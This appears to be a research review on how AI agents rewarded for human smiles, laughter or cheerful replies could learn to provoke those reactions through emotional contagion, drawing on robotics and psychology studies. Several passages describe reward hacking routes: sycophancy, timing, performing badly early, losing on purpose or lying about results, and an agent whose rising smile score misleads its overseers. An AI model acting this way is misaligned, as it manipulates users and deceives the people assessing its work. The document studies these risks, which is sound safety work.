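# Emotional contagion as a way for AI agents to earn rewards based on human reactions

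## How an agent trained on human reactions could come to provoke them

Robots, chatbots and other software agents can be trained on implicit feedback, which is information people give through their reactions without meaning to rate anything, such as a smile, a frown, a laugh or the mood of a typed reply. Most other training methods need someone to press a button or demonstrate the task, but people react to machines without being asked. They also react to things other than the quality of a machine's work, including its manner. People tend to return the smiles they see and the laughter they hear, which psychologists call emotional contagion. An agent rewarded for smiles might therefore get them by smiling at people, without doing its work any better.

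In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and designers would then use the result to reinforce more intelligent machines. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in *Magical Categories* and elsewhere, asking whether such a system would end up filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face. His answer addresses fake smiles, but not real smiles that a machine has prompted with little effort, because a perfectly accurate classifier would count those too.

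### EMPATHIC: faces as evidence about a task

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a game called Robotaxi, in which a bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and gained or lost a dollar with every point. The money was meant to make viewers care about the score, so that their facial expressions would reflect it. The researchers didn't ask them to teach the bus and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

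Cui and colleagues deliberately made the bus drive badly. After each pickup it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, so the camera recorded the viewer's reactions to many good and bad events. Software then extracted the movements of the viewer's facial muscles and head from the video, and a neural network learned to predict from a short stretch of those movements which of the three events had just happened. Cui and colleagues call this network the reaction mapping, and they gave it no information about the game so that they could use it for other tasks.

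In the live version, the bus started with no information about which objects were good. It kept a probability for every possible ordering of the three, from best to worst, and after each reaction it shifted probability towards the orderings that fitted the viewer's face. It then drove as if the most likely ordering were true. With ten new viewers, the bus outscored a random driver in nine of ten sessions. In seven, the ordering it finally rated most likely was one that leads to the best driving. These trials were informal (the viewers were unpaid friends of the researchers, recruited during the pandemic), but the mapping also worked for a robot arm that sorted cans from other objects. Its ranking of eight arm movements, based on viewers' faces, correlated with the true ranking at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is guessing.

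EMPATHIC used human reactions as evidence about the task. The bus inferred from the viewer's face what they wanted and then pursued that, without trying to make anyone smile. It also had few ways to provoke a smile, since it could only go straight, turn left or turn right, and it had no face or voice.

Other designs have neither of these protections. They use the human reaction itself as the reward, the number that training makes as large as possible, and they train an agent that can smile or joke. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes how, when an agent maximises a reward that people's feedback is still shaping, it can gain by influencing that feedback as well as by learning from it.

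### Four ways to obtain a smile

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard picture, in which an agent observes its surroundings and a rule called its policy picks an action. The surroundings respond, the agent collects some reward, and the loop starts again. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, but nothing in the loop records why the reward went up. The action space is the set of actions the agent can choose from, and exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they earn.

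If an agent is rewarded when a person smiles, it can earn that reward by doing the task better, as its designers intended.

The agent can also win approval by agreeing with or praising a person, which is called sycophancy. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for the wider case in which an agent manipulates a person into giving more positive feedback. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) coined "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to win short-term reward in ways that harm a person's long-term well-being. They list excessive flattery as an existing example.

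A less obvious way for an agent to collect smiles is to time its actions. People smile at their friends, their phones and passers-by, so an agent that acts when a group is already laughing will be rewarded for smiles it did not cause. It can also behave badly at first so that its later behaviour looks better by comparison. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in its first two episodes. The same later behaviour drew more positive feedback if the dog had behaved badly at first. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback declined. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse overall. In both cases people knew they were giving feedback, and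 in the second the researchers chose the strategy, but a learning agent that controlled its own effort could discover the same strategy.

Finally, the agent can show a display that spreads. A display is the outward sign of an emotion, in the face, voice, posture or wording, whether or not anyone feels the emotion. If people copy the agent's smile, or catch some of the cheerfulness it suggests, the reward rises with no change in how well the agent does the task. This is the own-expression effect, the change in a person's measured reaction that the agent's expression, voice or tone causes, with task performance held fixed. This route is probably the easiest to learn, because a smile is a single action that may work a little on nearly everybody, whereas flattery has to fit the person and timing has to fit the situation. Later sections examine the evidence on how strongly displays spread between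 people, and from machines to people.

### What a smile measures

A reward based on smiles usually depends only on a person's facial expression, which is separate from what they feel and what they think of the agent. Someone who watches a robot drop a cup may smile and feel amused but think the robot is useless. If a camera scores smiles, the robot will still be rewarded.

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that smiling accompanies happiness more often than chance would predict, but that the relationship is weak and variable. People feel things without showing them, and they sometimes smile to hide feelings such as anger at a boss. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a meta-analysis that found modest to low agreement between facial expressions and the emotions people reported. *More than just smiling* reports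 that, of 22 positive emotions elicited in the study, only eight had a characteristic expression that included a smile.

The link between smiles and task performance looks weaker still. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded how 49 people reacted to it. People smiled at 60% of the robot's errors, and in 62% of interactions they smiled when no error was happening. For laughter the figures were 35% and 33%. The two figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because the first counts single errors and the second counts whole interactions of around five minutes. If anything, this makes a smile a worse sign of good performance, because people had much less time to smile during an error. In EMPATHIC, too, smiles made up a large share of the reactions but did not correlate strongly with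 either good or bad events, and Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems had assumed a smile was praise.

Reactions are still useful as feedback. People grimaced at 21% of the coffee robot's errors and never at other times. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, detected robot errors from bystanders' facial reactions, captured with a neck-worn camera. EMPATHIC learned its mapping from data on which movements went with which events, with no built-in assumption that every smile was a good sign. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects and avoid obstacles, using rewards decoded from people's brain signals rather than their faces. The problem is specific to rewards that count smiles, laughter or cheerful words as good in themselves, and these are also the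 displays that an agent can most easily produce itself.

### A worked example

Imagine a robot that fetches things for people and earns 1 point whenever the person smiles. Suppose the chance of a smile on any one trial is

0.20 + 0.30 × (task success) + 0.15 × (agent smiles),

where each bracket is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. The numbers are invented, though the shape is reasonable: some people smile anyway, a success helps and a smile from the robot helps half as much. The robot currently succeeds half the time.

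| Robot's behaviour | Success rate | Chance of a human smile |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 50% | 0.35 |
| Neutral face, somewhat better at the task | 60% | 0.38 |
| Neutral face, perfect at the task | 100% | 0.50 |
| Smiling | 50% | 0.50 |
| Smiling, very poor at the task | 10% | 0.38 |

Raising the robot's success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.03 to its reward. Smiling adds 0.15, as much as raising its success rate from 50% to 100%. A smiling robot that succeeds 10% of the time therefore gets the same reward as a neutral one that succeeds 60% of the time.

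The size of the gain also decides how soon a learner can notice it. Smiles are noisy, so one trial tells it almost nothing. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for the number of trials per option that it takes to tell two proportions apart. At the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference) it reads

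n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With 0.35 for the neutral robot and 0.50 for the smiling one, the formula gives about 170 trials per option. With 0.35 and 0.38, for the task improvement, it gives about 4,000. The gap is this large because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule that halving the effect quadruples the sample. The task effect is a fifth of the smiling effect, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times the data.

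Learning algorithms update the policy after every batch of trials without testing for significance, and fairly often an update goes in the wrong direction. But the same arithmetic that applies to significance tests determines how long it takes for the right direction to win out. On these numbers, the agent learns to smile long before it learns the better way of fetching.

Training favors smiling even though success carries twice the weight in the formula, because the robot can choose to smile on any trial but cannot choose to succeed. It can only choose between ways of acting that succeed slightly more or less often, and noise makes those small differences hard to detect.

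The two effects in the example add up, so with enough data the robot's best policy is to both smile and fetch well. The harm comes before the robot learns that policy, partly because the people in charge can misread the score. If they see it rise from 0.35 to 0.50, they could easily believe that the robot has become perfect at the task when its success rate has not changed.

The robot in this example has no plan to manipulate anyone and doesn't need one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. An incentive exists whenever a behaviour raises the reward in training, while intent requires something like reasoning about how the behaviour serves a goal. A system can follow an incentive through trial and error without any intent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams,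 Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this in language models trained on approval from simulated users. Harmful ways of pleasing the user appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method explored only by random sampling and the starting model had safety training that discouraged harmful answers. Kirk and colleagues think such effects may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends them, since there is then no adversary to guard against.

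### When to expect it

Carroll and colleagues also stress that an agent may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data, training or capacity. So we should expect a robot that earns reward for people's smiles to learn to smile in order to get them only if four conditions hold.

1. The agent can vary its expression. A face, a voice or a choice of words has to be in the action space, which is why the EMPATHIC bus is safe from this particular problem.
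2. The expression moves the measured reaction. If people ignore the robot's smile, or find it creepy, there is nothing to gain.
3. Training tries the variation or has data on it. The agent has to smile on some trials and keep a straight face on others, or else learn from records of agents that did. Records are enough because designers can use them to train a reward model, a model that predicts the human reaction and whose prediction then serves as the reward.
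4. The gain exceeds the noise and the cost. In the worked example an effect of 0.01 in place of 0.15 would take about 36,000 trials per option to detect, far more than most robot studies collect. Smiling can also have a price, such as the time it takes or a penalty that the designers attach to it.

A little algebra shows how these fit together. Let p be the probability that the policy smiles, Δ the gain in reward from smiling and c its cost. For the simplest kind of learner, one that adjusts a single preference for smiling over not smiling in proportion to its effect on average reward, the expected push towards smiling on each trial is

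p(1 − p)(Δ − c).

If the expression has no effect, or lowers the reward more than it raises it, the last factor, Δ, is zero or negative and the agent does not learn to smile. The push is also zero, however large Δ is, if the agent never smiles (p = 0) or always smiles (1 − p = 0).

Training cannot reinforce one expression over another if the agent's expression is fixed. Reinforcement makes an action more likely when it earns more than the alternatives. A robot with a permanent painted grin may well collect extra smiles, but it collects them on every trial, whatever else it does. The grin raises the score of every action equally, so the robot can learn only about its other choices.

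There are two ways around this. First, an expression may come bundled with an action. If a programmer has made the robot grin whenever it tells a joke, the robot cannot learn to grin separately, but it can learn to tell more jokes, and the grin may earn part of the reward. Second, people can make the comparison themselves. A company that tries a cheerful voice and a flat one on two groups of customers, and keeps whichever gets the warmer response, has selected for the own-expression effect even though the agent itself learned nothing.

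Designers can also create the missing variation by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which deals with systems that change their users, warns that a change to the learning algorithm or training regime can expose an incentive that was already present but had not affected behaviour. If a robot already earns reward for people's smiles, letting the learned policy control its face would be such a change.

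## What one person's smile, laugh or cheerful message does to another

Most of what psychologists know about emotional contagion comes from experiments in which the smile, laugh or message came from another person. These experiments measure both changes in a person's face, voice or wording and changes in their feelings. An agent rewarded for smiles can earn its reward by changing the person's face, whether or not their feelings change.

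### Copied smiles

Mimicry means copying another person's expression, often within a second and without intending to. Copied smiles are often too faint to see, so researchers use facial electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of facial muscles through electrodes on the skin. They look mainly at the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together in a frown.

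The Swedish psychologist Ulf Dimberg and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Unconscious facial reactions to emotional facial expressions* (2000). They flashed a happy, angry or neutral face on a screen for 30 milliseconds and immediately covered it with a neutral one, so that viewers never consciously saw the first face. The viewers' facial muscles still reacted in ways that matched the first face. Dimberg's group later studied how well people can suppress these reactions and, according to innovations report, concluded that people do not fully control these muscles.

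Other laboratories have found the same for smiles, and less consistently for frowns. In *Perceiving Positive Facial Expression Can Relieve Depressive Moods*, people who looked at happy faces had clearly more activity in the smile muscle than people who looked at sad ones. The type of face accounted for about 23% of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained, a large effect by the usual conventions. Sad faces also drew more frowning. In *Effects of 25 mg oxazepam on emotional mimicry and empathy for pain*, happy faces raised activity in the smile muscle, but angry faces did not reliably make people frown. *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* found the same pattern in an experiment with 38 people.

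These effects can be statistically solid but physically tiny. In that experiment with 38 people, the smile muscle's average activity differed by about 0.2 microvolts between happy and angry faces, and happy faces barely raised it above its resting level. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) counted a smile as started only if the same muscle's activity peaked at 30 microvolts or more. The comparison is rough because an average over several seconds is always lower than the peak, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. A camera that scores smiles would probably miss much of the mimicry recorded in EMG studies.

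Visible smiles spread when people talk to each other. In *Smile Mimicry and Emotional Contagion in Audio-Visual Computer-Mediated Communication*, participants spoke over what they believed was a live video link with a partner working for the researchers, who either smiled broadly throughout or kept a neutral face. When the partner smiled, face-analysis software detected more of the muscle activity typical of genuine smiles in the participants, but they did not report feeling more joy. Of all the experiments on faces, this one comes closest to the situation of an agent with a reward camera, because software scored the participants' expressions.

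### From the face to the feeling

Facial feedback is the idea that making an expression produces or strengthens the matching emotion. If this is right, a person who copies a smile should feel a little happier. *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* traces the idea to Charles Darwin, William James and Carl Lange, and describes its most famous test, which Fritz Strack and colleagues published in 1988. Participants held a pen either between their teeth, which pushes the face into a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth found cartoons funnier.

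Seventeen research groups later repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. *Kinds of Replication* reports that the average difference in amusement was 0.03 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Strack objected that, among other changes, the new experiments pointed a camera at the participants, which could have made them self-conscious.

The wider evidence gives the idea more support. Coles, Larsen and Lench pooled 138 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found a small average effect (Cohen's d = 0.20, meaning that the averages being compared differed by 0.20 standard deviations). The Many Smiles Collaboration (2022), a team that included both supporters and critics of the hypothesis, then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. People reported somewhat more happiness after copying a smile from a photograph or moving their faces into a smile on instruction. The pen task gave inconclusive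 results.

People who rate their mood while posing an expression can easily guess what the researchers expect. This weakens the finding in Kravljaca and Stanley (2024), *SMILE, YOU'LL FEEL BETTER*, that people who posed an angry face reported much less happiness and more anger. The pen task hides its purpose better. A newer version of it, *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, found that the smiling posture made people rate happy faces more positively but had no significant effect on their ratings of neutral or angry ones. If that holds, facial feedback makes pleasant things seem more pleasant. People in all these studies made full, deliberate expressions, and there is little reason to expect as large an effect from a lip movement that only an electrode can detect.

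A few experiments measured mimicry and feelings in the same people. Olszanowski, Wróbel and Hess (2020), in *Mimicking and sharing emotions*, showed participants videos of people displaying happiness, anger or sadness. Participants copied the displays and reported the matching emotions, and their facial activity partly explained the link between what they saw and what they felt. Hess and Blairy, in *Facial mimicry and emotional contagion to dynamic emotional facial expressions*, had earlier looked for a link between mimicry and feelings in 41 women and did not find one. In *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation*, angry feelings spread even though nobody copied the angry faces. Viewers may feel worse because they take an angry face as a sign that something is wrong.

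People can also smile less without being less amused. In their first experiment, Mitschke and colleagues played jokes to 40 people and asked them to keep a straight face in one block of trials. In that block, people smiled much less but rated the jokes about as funny, at 2.25 on a five-point scale against 2.27 when they reacted freely. When they reacted freely, funnier jokes drew stronger smiles. So a smile can indicate how amused someone is until something else influences it, such as an instruction or another person's smile.

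### Voices and laughter

In *Mood contagion*, Neumann and Strack (2000) played people a recording of a dry philosophical text and told them the study was about comprehension. An actor read the text in a slightly happy or slightly sad voice. Listeners' moods moved toward the tone of the voice, although the words were the same and the listeners did not know what had changed their mood. When they repeated the text aloud, their own voices also took on some of the tone. The experiment is good evidence that a voice can change both how listeners sound and how they feel, because the participants had no reason to think anyone was interested in their mood.

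Laughter affects displays even more directly. In 1992, the psychologist Robert Provine played an 18-second recording from a novelty laugh box ten times to 128 students in their classrooms, and the students noted whether they laughed or smiled each time. Nearly half laughed the first time, but only three laughed the tenth time.

In *Hearing Someone Laugh and Seeing Someone Yawn*, De Weck, Perriard and colleagues (2022) point out that Provine's students could hear one another and that his instructions revealed what he was looking for. They tested 21 people one at a time in a soundproofed room, with a webcam whose indicator light they had switched off. Sixteen smiled or laughed at least once at recordings of laughter, but only two laughed aloud. Sound worked better than silent video, and the effect faded over the half-hour session.

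People respond less to a laugh they have heard many times, so an agent that spends months with one family may soon stop earning rewards for its laugh. An agent in a shop that meets each customer only once keeps earning them, because the laugh is new to every customer.

Added laughter also makes people rate jokes as funnier. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked a professional comedian to record 40 deliberately weak jokes, then added posed or spontaneous laughter after the punchlines. About 70 adults rated the jokes. According to The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks*, posed laughter made the jokes 5% funnier and spontaneous laughter 13%. The effect was similar in autistic and non-autistic listeners. The ratings show a change in opinion, not how much anyone laughed.

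In the third experiment by Mitschke and colleagues, 41 people heard jokes and, after each one, saw a three-second video of a person who either laughed or kept a neutral face. When participants could react freely, they rated jokes 2.41 out of 5 if laughter followed and 2.07 if it did not. When they were trying not to smile, the smile muscle still became active on 14% of trials with laughter and 8% of trials with a neutral face (d = 0.40). The gap in ratings may overstate what laughter adds, because a neutral face after a punchline could make a joke seem worse, and the experiment had no condition in which nobody responded.

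People also catch laughter against their will outside the laboratory. *Robert Provine* (Scott, Cai and Billing, 2022) analyses a 1991 BBC cricket broadcast in which one commentator made a mildly rude joke and began to laugh. His colleague tried to carry on with the scores, asked him to stop and, about half a minute later, was laughing too hard to speak. Scott and colleagues think the joke was poor and that each man was laughing mostly because the other was.

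### Written messages

The largest experiment on contagion used text. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook withheld some of their friends' posts, choosing ones with positive words for some users and ones with negative words for others. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

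People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest change was about one fewer positive word per thousand words written. The largest standardised effect was d = 0.02, a tenth of the average effect in the facial feedback literature.

Critics doubted that the experiment had measured emotion. The software matched words against a list, so it would score "not happy" as positive. Kross and colleagues (2019) later checked the method against Facebook users' own reports of how they felt. Counts of emotion words did not track those reports, although human readers' judgements of the same posts did. Users might also have picked up their friends' vocabulary, or held back good news when nobody else was sharing any. The experiment also caused a public dispute because Facebook had not asked the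 users for specific consent, and the journal published an expression of concern.

The objection about word counts matters much less for an agent that earns reward from the mood of people's replies. If the reward is based on the wording of those replies, the agent only needs the wording to change. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to what a chatbot could achieve. Facebook removed some posts that friends had addressed to nobody in particular, whereas a chatbot writes directly to one person who is about to answer.

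### Reflex or social signal

Psychologists disagree about why people copy displays of emotion. In the early 1990s, Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the classic account, in which a person sees a smile, copies it automatically, and then feels happier because of feedback from their own face. The findings on faces shown for 30 milliseconds and on people who could not keep a straight face support this account.

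Hess and Fischer (2013), in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation*, argue that people respond to what an expression means for their relationship with the other person. People return most smiles because doing so is friendly and takes almost no effort, whereas returning an angry look would escalate a quarrel. This explains why many experiments find mimicry of happy faces but few find mimicry of angry ones, a difference that a simple copying reflex would not predict.

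Laughter also fits the social account. Scott and colleagues report that a friend's laugh is much more contagious than a stranger's, and that babies do not catch laughter, so people must learn to do it. In *It's not funny if they're laughing*, Platow and colleagues (2005) played recorded laughter to students. The students laughed and smiled more if they believed it came from members of a group they identified with.

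In a recent experiment, *Neural mechanisms underlying the interactive exchange of facial emotional expressions*, 37 people put on a happy, neutral or angry expression toward a virtual character, which then reacted with a happy or angry face. When participants had smiled first, they clearly copied the character's smile (d = 0.57). The effect was smaller and not statistically significant after a neutral expression (d = 0.33), and close to zero after an angry one (d = 0.03).

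Not every result supports the social account. In *Exploring the Influence of Context on Emotional Mimicry and Intention*, friendly and unfriendly contexts made no overall difference to how much 44 people copied smiles, and context mattered only in combination with what the researchers had asked them to judge. In *Automatic mimicry reactions as related to differences in emotional empathy*, Sonnby-Borgström found that people high in empathy mimicked more than people low in empathy, even when the faces appeared for only 17 to 40 milliseconds. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a fast reaction can still depend on who is looking and at whom. But the evidence on anger, on friends and strangers, and on who smiled first is hard to explain without the social account.

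The accounts differ on what an agent would gain by smiling at everyone. If mimicry is automatic, the agent gets a small, dependable reward from almost anyone looking at it, whether it has just failed or succeeded, so it would do best to smile all the time.

If mimicry is a social signal, the reward an agent gets from smiling depends on the person and the moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's smile raises the chance of a human smile by 0.15 when the person is in a friendly mood and lowers it by 0.05 when they are not, and that people are friendly 40% of the time. An agent that always smiles gains 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 per trial. An agent that smiles only when it recognises a friendly mood gains 0.06. Both agents would learn to smile because both gains are positive, but the selective one earns twice as much. Its behaviour would also be harder to recognise as a way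 of collecting reward, because it would look like tact.

### Smiles as part of the job

Many shops, hotels and restaurants have required their staff to smile at customers for decades. Barger and Grandey (2006), in *Service with a smile and encounter satisfaction*, sent observers to record how strongly employees and customers smiled during 173 service encounters. Customers returned the employees' smiles, but their own smiling did not explain how satisfied they were afterwards. Their satisfaction depended on how good they thought the service had been.

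Employees who smiled more also received higher ratings for quality, so a friendly face can still influence the result if a question about quality replaces the smile count.

How genuine a smile looks seems to matter more than how much a person smiles. In *Are all smiles created equal?* (Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues, 2006), 223 people took part in a simulated service encounter with trained actors, who varied how much they smiled and how authentic their friendliness appeared. Authenticity improved the customers' emotional state, while the amount of smiling had no detectable effect. The advantage of spontaneous over posed laughter in the experiment with weak jokes is consistent with this. Mimicry may help people tell the difference, since *The Perception and Mimicry of Facial Movements Predict Judgments of Smile Authenticity* links viewers' own muscle activity to how genuine they judged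 a smile to be.

In *Is "service with a smile" enough?* (2005), Grandey, Fisk and colleagues filmed a hotel clerk checking in a guest with a genuine-looking or a fake-looking smile, and doing the job well or badly. The genuine-looking smile made the clerk seem friendlier in either case, but it raised satisfaction only when the clerk did the job well.

This is reassuring for a designer who rewards satisfaction, because an incompetent agent would gain little from a better smile. It is less reassuring for one who rewards returned smiles or impressions of friendliness. The need for authenticity does not offer much protection either, because the "authentic" smiles in both experiments came from performers following instructions. Authenticity here means a way of moving the face, which an agent with enough control over its expression could in principle learn by trial and error.

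### Which channels move displays and which move feelings

Laughter and visible smiles are the most reliable at changing other people's facial expressions. By the sample-size formula from the worked example, a learner would need about 420 trials per option to distinguish the smile rates of 14% and 8% in the laughter experiment. A robot that tells jokes in public could collect that many, and its audience would not usually be trying to keep a straight face.

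The matching formula for averages is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², which gives about 39,000 people per group for the Facebook effect of d = 0.02. Only services with very many users, such as popular chatbots, could learn from an effect that small.

The evidence suggests that hearing someone's voice or laughter affects people's feelings more than seeing a smile alone. Tone of voice changed people's moods without their knowing why, and other people's laughter made jokes seem funnier. Facial feedback is weak, and people who smiled back over the video link felt no happier than those who had no smile to return. It is still unclear whether cheerful text changes how people feel, because the Facebook researchers counted words and did not ask anyone about their feelings.

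## How people respond to expressive robots, virtual characters and chatbots

Emotional contagion could fail when the sender is a machine, because people know that a robot or an animated face has no reason to be happy. Machines allow better-controlled experiments than human actors do, because researchers can change a machine's expression while keeping its words and its work the same. Any difference in people's reactions is then close to a direct measurement of the own-expression effect.

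### Returned smiles in conversation

In *Smile and the world will smile with you* (Krämer, Kopp and colleagues, 2013), 104 people made small talk for eight minutes with a virtual agent, a computer-generated character. The agent smiled often at some participants, occasionally at others and never at the rest. People smiled for longer when the agent smiled, but its smiling had no distinct effect on how they rated it. Liew, Mat Zin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of a Pedagogical Agent's Smiling Expression on the Learner's Emotions*, add that people returned the smiles even when they had not consciously noticed them.

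If a designer wanted such an agent to be good company and rewarded it for each second that people smiled, the agent would be pushed to smile often. Rewarding it with people's ratings at the end of the conversation would give it little reason to smile or not, because the ratings barely changed. As in the worked example, a designer could misread a rising smile count, this time as a sign that people were enjoying the agent more.

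The lack of a difference in ratings is weaker evidence than the longer smiles. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 35 people. By the sample-size formula for averages, comparing two groups that small reliably detects only differences of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation. Frequent smiling may therefore have made the agent slightly more likeable without the experiment detecting it. Groups of this size were large enough to detect the effect on people's own smiles, so an agent would probably need hundreds of conversations to learn from it rather than tens of thousands.

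Other experiments on liking give mixed results. In one, people who walked up to a character in virtual reality judged it more positively when it smiled. In *Smile mimicry smoothens human-virtual human interactions* (Fasya, van den Bos and colleagues, 2023), participants watched ten virtual humans tell a neutral story and smile at set moments. Participants copied the smiles, and more copying went with more liking and trust, which the researchers measured partly with an investment game. But people may copy characters because they already like them, and Diana (2026) notes in *Interactional beings* that researchers still debate how mimicry relates to liking.

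Oh, Bailenson and colleagues (2016), in *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, had pairs of people talk through digital avatars that reproduced their facial movements live. For some pairs, the software made the smiles slightly bigger. Those pairs felt more positive afterwards and described the conversation in more positive words, though more than 90% of participants did not notice the change. Each avatar's smile still began with a person's smile, so the result may not carry over to a machine that smiles on its own. But an agent could find this kind of small, rarely noticed adjustment by trial and error.

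### A creepy android

Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, used an android bust of Albert Einstein with 31 motors that move its artificial skin into human expressions. They told students it was a robot, sat them opposite it and asked them only to watch while it made happy and angry faces. Electrodes recorded the activity of the students' facial muscles.

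In 18 of the 19 students with usable recordings, activity in the smile muscle followed the android's cheek motor, typically with a delay of about a second. Activity in the frown muscle followed the brow motor in 11 of the 19. The analysis used the delay that gave the best match, which can produce matches by chance, but the researchers found no overall correlation when they paired muscles with the wrong motors. The android's angry face also pulled its cheeks into a grimace, and the students' smile muscles became more active then too. A reward based on that muscle alone would therefore give the robot a small reward for looking angry.

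People did not have to like the android or think it had a mind to copy its expressions. A separate group who met it in person gave it an average of 6.8 out of 9 for creepiness. Students who saw it on video thought it had less free will than a fish and less emotion than a cheetah. In the video experiment, people who felt uncomfortable with it copied its expressions about as much as those who did not. This suggests that a creepy robot may still get smiles back when it smiles.

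Students copied the android's expressions much less on video than in person. In the video experiment, 29 students watched clips of the android and of a man making the same expressions. They copied both the smiles and the frowns of the man. Only the students who had rated the android as relatively human-like copied its smiles, and they did so weakly. Nobody reliably copied its frowns. The two experiments used different students, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that a robot gains more from smiling in person than on a screen. Conversation may partly offset this disadvantage of screens, since Krämer's participants smiled back at a virtual character they talked with.

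Nearly all the students responded to the android in the room, but only weakly. Their muscle activity was about ten times as strong when Hofree and colleagues asked them to copy its expressions on purpose. A camera would probably miss much of the spontaneous response, as it would with mimicry of human faces, so the longer smiles in Krämer's conversations are more relevant to an agent whose reward comes from a camera.

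### When a smile is bad news

In a later experiment with the same kind of android, people did not copy its expressions at all. Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018), in *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, had 27 students play 32 rounds of a dice game with it. The android was sometimes a teammate, whose win was also the student's, and sometimes an opponent. Students saw their own dice but not the android's. They learned the result either from a line of text or from the android's face, which smiled if it had won and frowned if it had lost.

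The students smiled more when they won and frowned more when they lost, and it made little difference whether the android signaled the result with a smile or a frown. So when the android was an opponent, its frowns made students smile. Students' expressions also changed more when they learned the result from the android than when they read it on the screen.

An agent rewarded for smiles could exploit this by losing on purpose in a game of skill, or by lying about who won. Hofree and colleagues told the students that the android's expressions were honest, and the students had no other way to find out who had won those rounds. An android free to choose its own expressions would have collected the most smiles by always showing the one that meant "you won". People would presumably stop believing it once they could check the results. Both tricks would earn the agent reward without emotional contagion.

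A person's own expression also affects how they respond to the machine's. In *Returning a smile*, Kroczek and Mühlberger (2022) cued 68 people to smile, frown or keep a neutral face at a virtual character, which responded about two seconds later with a happy or an angry face. After people had smiled, a happy face produced more activity in their smile muscle than an angry one (d = 0.32). The difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant after they had kept a neutral face (d = 0.24), and close to zero after they had frowned (d = 0.09). The differences followed the same order in the later experiment with 37 people, in which a virtual character also reacted to participants' expressions. People also found the exchange most pleasant when the character returned their smile.

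Kroczek and Mühlberger avoid calling this mimicry because the smiles participants had made on cue were still fading when the character answered. A happy answer may have prolonged an old smile rather than started a new one. The distinction matters for psychology but makes very little difference to an agent that earns reward for each second a person smiles. Such an agent would do best to smile just after the person does.

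The frown muscle, by contrast, was more active when the character looked angry than when it looked happy (d = 0.55), whatever the participant had done first. If a designer subtracts frowns from smiles, looking happy also raises the agent's reward by reducing frowns, and this effect depends less on the person's own expression.

*Time to Smile* (Kroczek and Mühlberger, 2023) varied the delay before a virtual character returned people's expressions and asked 40 participants how strongly they felt it was reacting to them. The feeling peaked at delays of about 700 milliseconds, close to the median delay of 780 milliseconds that the paper cites between genuine smiles in human conversation. Smiles felt more responsive than frowns at short delays and less responsive at long ones. The experiment did not test whether a well-timed smile gets more smiles back, but an agent that controls the timing of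 its expressions could test this itself.

### Moods, bodies and concentration

A robot can convey a mood through its gestures, even if its face doesn't move. In one experiment, people played a game in which they imitated a small humanoid robot's arm gestures, while researchers varied how it moved to suggest a good or bad mood. People recognised the mood even when nobody had told them to look for it. In the easy version of the game, the mood they reported feeling also matched the robot's.

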